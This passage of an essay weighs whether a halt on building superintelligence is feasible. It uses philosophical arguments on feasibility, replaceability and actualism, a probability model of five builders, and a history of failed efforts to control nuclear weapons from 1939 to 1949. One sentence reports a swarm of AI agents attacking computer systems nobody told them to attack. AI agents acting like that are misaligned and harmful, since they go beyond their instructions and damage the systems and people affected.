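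No single agent controls whether superintelligence comes to exist, and humanity has no government to carry out an instruction not to build it. Estlund holds that a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do their parts. A halt easily meets this condition, because holding back takes no special skill, but the condition is only a minimum. No single driver can make all the drivers in a city stay at home tomorrow, even though each of them is able to.

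The claim that superintelligence should not exist is therefore best understood as a judgement about an outcome. It can guide action only if it is turned into duties for people or institutions that can carry them out. For example, a company can decline to train a model, a legislature can pass a law, and the American and Chinese governments can negotiate.

### Feasibility and unwillingness

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* defines a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. This has to mean more than bare possibility, because almost every political proposal is possible in some formal sense, including the utopias of anarchists and communists (Lawford-Smith 2011). Many philosophers therefore ask how likely success would be if the relevant people tried, which makes feasibility a matter of degree.

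People often confuse whether a halt is feasible with whether it is likely. Suppose a ten-year halt would have a 60 per cent chance of holding if the United States and China both tried, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they will try. The halt is fairly feasible, although the chance that it will happen this way is only 6 per cent. Someone who calls it infeasible because of the 6 per cent has mistaken a forecast for a limit on what the two governments can do. Moral argument can raise the 10 per cent by giving governments a reason to try, but it can do little to raise the 60 per cent, which depends on inspectors, chips and how fast better methods spread.

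People sometimes call something infeasible when they are only unwilling to do it. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. The plea fails because Bill would succeed if he tried. It would still fail if everyone else were just as selfish and made the same plea. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot bring itself to give up the profits from its next model is still able to give them up, and so is an entire industry.

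David Wiens challenged the idea that people can still do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund's *Reply to Wiens* (2015) defended it. Nicholas Southwood thinks Estlund's argument fails, but that its failure points to a different defence of the same conclusion.

A bigger difficulty in applying it to superintelligence is that a builder may be reluctant to stop out of distrust as well as selfishness. A government that would gladly stop if its rival did is less like Bill than like another of Estlund's characters, who could save several lives by crossing a high glass bridge but is too afraid of heights to step onto it. Estlund thinks this person still does wrong, though the fear may excuse it. A government that rightly fears its rival has more than an excuse, because stopping alone might not save the lives.

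Estlund also limits his conclusion to principles. He defends standards of justice that people may never live up to, but he calls any proposal for an actual institution worthless if it ignores how people will behave. He repeats in *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) that he is not defending practical proposals. So the builders' unwillingness to stop cannot refute the claim that superintelligence should not exist, but it can be a decisive objection to a draft treaty. Negotiators can respond by changing the treaty's terms, because threats and incentives partly determine what people can bring themselves to do. Bill, for example, might manage to take his rubbish to the dump if the council fined him.

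### "If I refuse, someone else will"

A builder may accept all this and reply that refusing would achieve nothing, because somebody else would do the work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reply in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better not to develop them, but points out that another scientist would take the job. A contract killer could often say the same, which is one reason to distrust the argument. Still, anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute, since the consequences look the same either way.

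Glover does not think the common retort "What if everyone did that?" works. The full description of the act is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone did that, the weapons research would go on just as before. If the description leaves out what other people will do, asking the question can lead to disastrous decisions. A state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because all would be well if every state did, and then be the only one that had.

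Glover's argument from side effects is stronger. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and the scientist can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job while secretly planning to work slowly would mean years of deceit, which tends to spread to the rest of a person's life. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, in what Glover calls a spiral, just as each person who sells during a run on a currency makes others more likely to sell.

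These effects may not be large. Glover concedes that a scientist with little influence, a big family and few other prospects might be right to take the job. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have a much larger effect.

Some people would refuse to take part even if they knew that refusing would change nothing. Glover connects this attitude with Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like this, but he suspects that their principle puts their own moral purity above the people who suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it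 breaks. One can likewise admire a researcher who resigns and still doubt that the resignation did any good.

Small contributions can still add up. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager. The villagers go just as hungry, and Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. He contrasts this with an election, where one vote matters only if it changes the result. Whether superintelligence ever exists is all or nothing, like the election, but many small contributions can shift the date it arrives. If a thousand researchers together bring it forward by two years, each is responsible on average for about seventeen hours. One researcher's refusal could therefore have a small value to someone who wants delay,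 unless a replacement does the same work just as fast.

Anthropic used a version of the replaceability argument in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the main justification was a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic warned in its policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This goes further than Glover's scientist, who said only that refusing would make no difference. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, came closer to the scientist's version when he told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

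Side effects matter in both versions. A pause by a leading company might embarrass its competitors or give a government grounds to act. In September 2026, several chief executives called for slower development soon after one of Anthropic's leading researchers resigned, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The resignation may have had the kind of influence Glover describes, but the timing does not show that it caused the calls. Amodei gave two other reasons, the acceleration of AI research and a swarm of AI agents that had attacked computer systems nobody told them to attack.

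### Five builders

To see how much one refusal might matter, suppose five builders are trying to create superintelligence, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3.1 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96.9 per cent. The table shows how various changes would affect the chance that at least one succeeds.

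| Change | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 96.9% |
| One builder refuses | 93.8% |
| One refuses, and the other four each rise to 58% | 96.9% |
| One refuses, and the other four each fall to 40% | 87.0% |
| One government stops three of the five | 75.0% |
| Four builders refuse | 50.0% |
| Every builder's chance falls to 10% | 41.0% |

An argument that fully persuades one builder not to build lowers the total chance by only about three points. Even that gain disappears if the builder's staff, chips and investors move to the other four and raise each one's chance to 58 per cent. If the refusal instead makes the others more cautious, the reduction is several times larger. Both Glover's scientist and the scientist's critic could therefore be right, depending on how the remaining builders respond.

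An argument that affects all five builders does better than one that fully persuades only four. It might persuade investors who fund all five, engineers who move between them, or the chipmakers that supply them. Governments matter for the same reason. A legislature with authority over three of the builders could stop all three at once, and an agreement between two governments might cover all five.

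### Professor Procrastinate

Someone with influence over the outcome who hears an argument against building superintelligence must still decide whether to aim for the best course or for the best course given what others will do. Philosophers study a related question through an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes a version in which a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. The professor is able to comment and is the best person to do so, but after agreeing would put it off and never do it. A ban on superintelligence can have a similar structure.

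| | Professor Procrastinate | A ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | Agrees and writes the comments | States agree to a ban and keep it |
| **Second best** | Declines, and someone less suitable helps | No ban, but companies develop AI more safely |
| **Worst** | Agrees and never writes them | Careful states stop, and a careless one continues in secret |

Possibilists say that Professor Procrastinate should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing the professor can do. Actualists say that the professor should decline, because agreeing would in fact lead to the worst result. But possibilism can require a first step that ends in disaster, and actualism seems to excuse people from a duty because they would not carry it out.

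Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think Professor Procrastinate ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write, though nobody can do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes them pointing out that the reason for saying no is that Procrastinate would not write after saying yes. If Procrastinate did say yes and write, that reason would no longer apply, and Procrastinate would have done everything required. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them adding that the options one should compare depend on which question one is asking.

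Estlund takes no side between them, but he agrees that a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do one of them alone. He observes that steak sauce is good with steak but not necessarily without it. Similarly, a halt by the most careful companies would be valuable as part of a general halt, but on its own it might just leave the work to less careful companies.

The comparison with Procrastinate is limited, because the professor's later failure is his own, whereas the American government does not control what China does. Even a possibilist can tell the American government to plan for a rival that cheats, because the best it can do depends on how others behave. If the advice is for all the states together, cheating is part of their own conduct, like Procrastinate's delay. Two people can therefore disagree about a ban because one is thinking about what a single government should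 do and the other about what all governments should do.

Advising someone is different from judging what they ought to do. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should probably advise declining. Possibilists can accept this and still say that Procrastinate ought to agree and write, because the friend's options differ from Procrastinate's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Fred Feldman's example of a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to do so. Someone who believes superintelligence should never exist may likewise have good reason to advise a company on safeguards, and would not be conceding that the company should build it.

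### Campaigning for a ban and making development safer

The second-best problem seems to be an argument against campaigning for a ban. Suppose a ban that everyone obeys is worth 100, safer development without a ban is worth 60, and a ban that only careful builders obey is worth 20. Enacting the ban then makes sense only if the probability that everyone obeys it, *q*, is above one half, because that is when its expected value, 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*), exceeds 60.

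But a failed campaign for a ban will usually result in no ban at all, which leaves roughly the second-best outcome, minus whatever the campaigners could have achieved by working on safety instead. Assuming that work would have been worth 2 points, the campaign is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a well-kept ban by at least about 5 percentage points and does not make a badly kept one more likely.

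Safety work and campaigning for a ban compete for money, skilled people and legislators' time. The competition does more damage if safety work reassures people so much that they stop supporting a ban, or if a campaign makes companies unwilling to talk to outsiders. The two can also help each other. Inspectors who learn to evaluate models inside companies would be useful under safety rules and would know what to look for under a ban.

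Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, has proposed a plan that includes both a pause and regulation. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the first step is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. Development would resume only if these failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland also supports several of Amodei's proposals for regulating companies that continue to build, so the two aims do not compete in this plan.

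The weak point in this plan is the judgement that negotiations have failed. Companies that want to resume and officials who never expected the talks to succeed will be tempted to make it early. Lifland's condition that China must seem determined to race "come what may" sets a high bar, but leaves open who decides whether the evidence meets it.

### Declaring a halt infeasible

Some critics of the inevitability argument say that people who call a halt infeasible help make it infeasible. Amodei is a good test case. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI brings great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

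The second and third reasons concern whether a pause is desirable, and a pause could give up great benefits and still be feasible. The first reason bears on feasibility only if authoritarian states would keep developing AI during the pause. It is a strong objection to a pause by the democracies alone, but it does not show that a pause including China is infeasible. If Anthropic would stop once it thought AI could not be safe, then at least one company is able to stop.

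In the same essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of builders and societies change the risk. Whether AI gets built could also depend on those choices. He would presumably answer that a builder can control its own safeguards but not whether others stop. That is reasonable for one company, but less so for a group of companies and governments that could act together.

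Amodei's views have also changed with circumstances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning stronger ones. He now thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He distinguishes a slowdown from a halt, but his argument that researchers could now use the time well also supports a pause. His reasons against a pause, which concern China and the benefits of AI, would have to outweigh that argument.

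A forecast can be self-fulfilling if the people it describes act on it. For example, a bank's largest depositor who predicts the bank's collapse may well help to cause it. Amodei is in a similar position, because he runs one of the leading AI companies and others listen to him. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably when he called for slower development in September. Karpf, who thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, also notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's forecast carefully, but it does not make the forecast false.

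Such statements matter more when the decision is close. In the two-state game described earlier, a government should hold back if it is at least 63 per cent confident that its rival will. Suppose it is 65 per cent confident, but American executives repeatedly say that a pause is infeasible, and its confidence falls to 60 per cent. The executives would then have helped to cause the race they predicted. If the government's confidence had started at 20 or 90 per cent, losing five points would not have changed its decision.

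The Procrastinate example helps show where the charge is fair. A friend can truthfully say that Procrastinate will not write the comments, and can plan accordingly. When Procrastinate says it, it is an excuse, because Procrastinate could make it false by writing them. Amodei is partly in the friend's position and partly in Procrastinate's. He can only predict what Beijing will do, but he helps decide what Anthropic will do and has some influence over the other American companies and Washington. If a pause is infeasible partly because leading American companies would refuse to join, he should say whether Anthropic would refuse.

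If a ban would probably collapse into the worst outcome, people who know this should say so, because a campaigner who hides the risk could do a lot of harm. They should also explain what makes a halt infeasible. If the problem is that China would cheat and nobody could detect it, for example, engineers can work on detection. Saying only that a halt will never happen can discourage people who might otherwise have tried.

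### When moral argument has practical force

A moral argument can change what gets built only if it reaches people whose choices affect the outcome and who are not already doing what it recommends. In the example of the five builders, persuading one company to stop lowers the chance of superintelligence by 3.1 percentage points, while a law that stops three lowers it by 21.9. The legislature is the better target even if the company is five times as likely to be persuaded. If the chances of persuading them are 50 per cent for the company and 10 per cent for the legislature, the expected reductions are about 1.6 points for the company and 2.2 for the legislature.

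The argument also has to recommend something its audience can do. A senator who is told that superintelligence should not exist still needs a specific action to take, such as voting for a bill. And people who would hold back only if others did need inspections, penalties or some other assurance that the others will hold back, even if they accept the moral argument.

Builders who think superintelligence would probably kill them don't need a moral argument, because they already have a selfish reason to stop. Moral argument is most needed when a builder expects to gain and other people bear much of the risk, but that is also when the builder has the strongest motive to ignore it. The argument may then work better on people who bear the risk or whose cooperation the builder needs, such as voters, employees and allied governments. They can make building harder even if they never change the builder's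 mind.

A sound argument may also come too late, because people find it harder to stop a project once they have committed money and careers to it. By the summer of 1945, when scientists urged restraint in the Franck Report and in Leo Szilárd's petition, the American government had already spent three years building the bomb.

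## Attempts to prevent a nuclear arms race, 1939 to 1949

The Franck Report and Szilárd's petition came late in a series of attempts to prevent nuclear weapons, or at least a race to build them. Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, made the first attempt. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea in 1934, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In a study of Szilárd summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace found that the patent neither hid the technology nor brought it to the military's attention.

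In 1935 Szilárd proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results with one another and publish none of them. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history, quotes Szilárd's prediction that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind, because nobody had yet discovered fission.

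### A pact of silence among physicists

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, whereas Szilárd thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen.

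On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold their results, and that he might send a cable later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable arrived for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

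The Columbia group had found the same thing and finished writing up the work on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal *Physical Review* delay the papers. When Fermi heard of the French publication, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released.

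On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that they would get credit for their discoveries, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, as did the editor of *Physical Review* and a competing laboratory in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it.

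The French declined. They cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, since the American press had known of related work since February. Joliot-Curie then wrote that he agreed with the principle, but that a pact had to include every laboratory able to study the question. Weart adds that the French team refused because it believed in open science, expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and needed the prestige of being first to raise money. The team also thought that only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the pact. A letter from Fermi or Bohr would have been more convincing.

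This resembles the assurance game described earlier. The French might have kept quiet if they had expected everyone else to, but they had learned from Fermi's letter only that they had a competitor. A joint appeal by Fermi and Bohr in February might have changed their minds, though they would still have doubted whether manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany.

On 22 April 1939 the French team published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. A week later Germany held a secret meeting on fission and then began a nuclear project in its war office, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022). Grace concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. The timing supports this, but withholding the estimate might not have delayed them for long. Ord notes that after the discovery of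 fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week.

Szilárd later had more success in keeping research secret. He persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and in 1940 he persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold the idea of a plutonium bomb. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

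Secrecy may have mattered less than this suggests. Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have missed Fermi's paper too, had it been published. Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

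### The project outlives its purpose

Szilárd also helped to start the American bomb project. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible, and Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved little. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the work in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The increase came after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in 1941 to find out why the Americans had not responded to a British report that a bomb was practical.

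Many of the scientists feared that Germany would otherwise be the only country with the bomb. Ord considers the fear reasonable given what they knew, and it explains how the same man could try to suppress a technology and then urge a government to develop it. But Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having come close to a bomb. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

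The project continued anyway, and the first test took place in July 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Hardly anyone else left the project. CERN Courier describes another scientist who forgot to think about why he had joined. By this time the government had other reasons to finish the bomb. It wanted to end the war with Japan without an invasion, and some officials hoped to impress the Soviet Union.

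### Appeals to the governments that were building it

Bohr tried to prevent an arms race before the bomb existed. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating international control. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, Bohr called for an open exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons and factories.

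Churchill dismissed Bohr's proposal. Ord writes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that Bohr only thought he had, and that he mainly made Roosevelt suspect him of being a security risk. A note that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled in September 1944 supports their account. It rejected the proposal and called for inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

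Ord thinks Bohr's plan had little downside, because Soviet spies were already taking the secrets it would have shared. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know about the spying, so the argument is better in hindsight than it would have been in 1944. Secrecy also did not prevent distrust, because Stalin's government knew from its spies that its allies were building a bomb without telling it, and by early 1945 it knew that they were buying up the world's uranium.

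The Franck Report of June 1945 came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where staff had largely solved the main technical problems and had time to think about the future. A committee under the physicist James Franck asked the Secretary of War not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and suggested demonstrating it on a desert or a barren island before representatives of many nations. The committee argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control, and that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered various demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender.

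Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed their petition on 17 July, the day after the first test. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them, and to consider the danger of an arms race before deciding. The petition never reached him. The bomb already existed, so the signatories were trying to influence what followed from it. They had few ways to do so, because Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee in 1941, and the project's scientists had orders not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks excluding the scientists was a serious mistake, because much of the best thinking about the weapon's consequences came from them.

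### International ownership

After Hiroshima, governments openly discussed what Bohr had proposed in private. In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led a committee to prepare an American position. The committee relied on a group of consultants around Oppenheimer and produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

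The report started from the premise that inspection alone would fail. A factory that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owners intended. The report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than any state, should own the world's uranium mines, refine the ore, and own and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States could still operate power stations and do research under licence. Any secret enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intent.

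The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would see it happen and would have comparable plants within reach. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. It could not physically stop a state from breaking the agreement to build weapons, but it was meant to keep any state from gaining much of a head start.

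The report had two weak points. It suggested that the authority could "denature" the fuel for national power stations by mixing in an isotope that would spoil it for bombs and be very hard to remove. Other scientists soon pointed out that this was speculative, and it has never worked as hoped. The harder problem was that the United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last, and the report did not specify when the country would stop making more bombs.

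### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it substantially. He began his presentation on 14 June 1946 with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that implicitly rejected Baruch's.

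| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mines and factories** | The authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages only the most dangerous activities, and private companies mine and refine under its supervision | States keep them |
| **Violations** | Other states get early warning and can respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no state can veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |
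| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up last, at no fixed date | The United States gives them up last, and a survey of Soviet resources comes first | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters, so that a great power could not block its own punishment, which might include atomic attack. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was not worth fighting over, because punishing a great power would mean war, and a veto would not stop states that were willing to go to war. But the Soviet Union faced a council full of American allies, and the veto was its main protection there. Baruch had also praised his position so highly to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

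The order in which each side had to make concessions mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required it to reveal its progress and its uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. The Soviet plan put the risk on the United States, which would give up its bombs almost at once with only weak means of checking that nobody else was building any.

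Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch was at most weakly committed and preferred no deal to one that required major concessions, and they cite a historian who regards his plan as a propaganda ploy. They add that the Soviet government did not expect its own proposal to succeed.

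In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had in effect failed, because it was useless without Soviet participation and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spying had probably sped up its work by one or two years, according to estimates Ord reports, but Soviet scientists also learned from what the Americans disclosed. An official history published days after Hiroshima mentioned a fault that had shut down reactors. The editors cut that sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions realized that the fault must be important. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb would work, which was one of the most valuable secrets. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 the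 world had more than 10,000.

### Was there ever a real chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of the 1946 negotiations was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given the bomb up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to strike the Soviet Union. American leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. On this reading, the two rivals could not have reached an agreement, however well they negotiated.

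On a more hopeful reading, the attempts failed because of secrecy, bad timing and Baruch's terms. There is good evidence for this on the American side. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium, so few people could question it. Yet Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science administrators, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed the air force had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. The American monopoly was therefore much smaller than officials believed, and would end much sooner. With accurate figures, they might have made a more generous offer to give it up.

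Timing also hurt efforts to control the bomb. So few people knew about it that serious work on a control scheme hardly began until after Hiroshima. By the time the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was ready, the discovery of Soviet atomic spies had turned many Americans against sharing anything. Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, had suggested a simpler bargain in September 1945, in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb while the West shared peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use its own bombs. But it had no safeguards, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

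The pessimistic reading is more convincing for 1946, because better American decisions would not have changed Stalin's. Avoiding the mistakes might still have helped a little, but other obstacles would have remained, just as one refusal among the five builders raised the chance that nobody would succeed only from about 3 per cent to 6. Those who blame Baruch for wasting a chance could be right even if the chance was tiny.

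It is less clear what Stalin would have accepted in 1944, when the United States had no bomb to surrender and was still allied with the Soviet Union. But he already disliked inspectors, and nobody knows how he would have answered Bohr. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so they have less evidence for their confident claims about Stalin than for their account of the American side.

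If rivals cannot agree to forgo a technology, a country can only try to deny it to others or use force, and neither was a good option in the 1940s. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolise. Some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten it with war. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were. A preventive attack would have required much the same information as an inspection agreement, and would probably have started a general war in which Soviet troops occupied much of Europe. The pessimistic reading therefore suggests working on what makes agreement impossible, for instance by finding ways to check a rival's promises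 without exposing the rival to attack.

On the hopeful reading, controls may work better if they start before anyone has the technology, because nobody then has to give it up. In 1946 either the United States had to disarm first or the Soviet Union had to reveal its secrets first, and no sequence of stages satisfied both. Early warnings are easy to doubt, however. In the spring of 1939, when a handful of laboratories could still have kept their results secret, Fermi, Bohr and Joliot-Curie all thought that a bomb was many years away or would never work. Hiroshima removed that doubt, but by then the United States had a monopoly to protect and the Soviet Union had a reason to build its own bomb quickly.

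## What mass campaigns against nuclear weapons achieved

By the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and opponents of the weapons turned from private appeals to public campaigns. Two were especially large. One opposed nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in 1963 won a treaty that met part of its demand. The other, in the early 1980s, called for a freeze on all new nuclear weapons. The two countries never adopted the freeze, although major arms agreements followed within a decade.

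Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, thinks public opinion was the critical factor when governments limited or gave up nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* reports that Wittner sees a correlation between the movement's peaks and vigorous action on arms control. The correlation proves little by itself, because a frightening event can bring people onto the streets and also give leaders their own reasons to negotiate, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably did. Officials' private statements and the order of events are better evidence of the campaigners' influence.

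### Fallout and the campaign against testing

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons (the energy of 8 million tons of TNT) but got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the radioactive fallout made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of the crew.

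The following year Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto with nine other signatories, including Joliot-Curie and Rotblat. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they asked governments to renounce war. No government did, but the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met.

Other campaigners asked only for an end to testing. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition for a test ban treaty signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. In the United States, the magazine editor Norman Cousins and others founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. In its first newspaper advertisement, SANE argued that stopping tests would end the contamination and provide "a place to begin" on the larger question of armaments.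 It grew to about 25,000 members. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, went further and called on Britain to give up its bomb whatever other countries did. Tens of thousands joined its marches, but Britain kept the bomb.

Fallout from nuclear tests contaminated people's food. It contained strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium, so the body stores it in bones and teeth. By 1959 it was turning up in American wheat and milk. That year, scientists and dentists in St Louis began asking families for children's baby teeth, and they collected 320,000 over twelve years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Their early results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s.

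In November 1961 women in 60 American cities held a one-day strike against the arms race. The strike grew into the group Women Strike for Peace, whose members marched under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison" and urged families to threaten to cancel their milk deliveries. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) notes that the organisers put the number of strikers at 50,000, but that the group's own historian could not verify that figure.

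The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

### Why the ban was only partial

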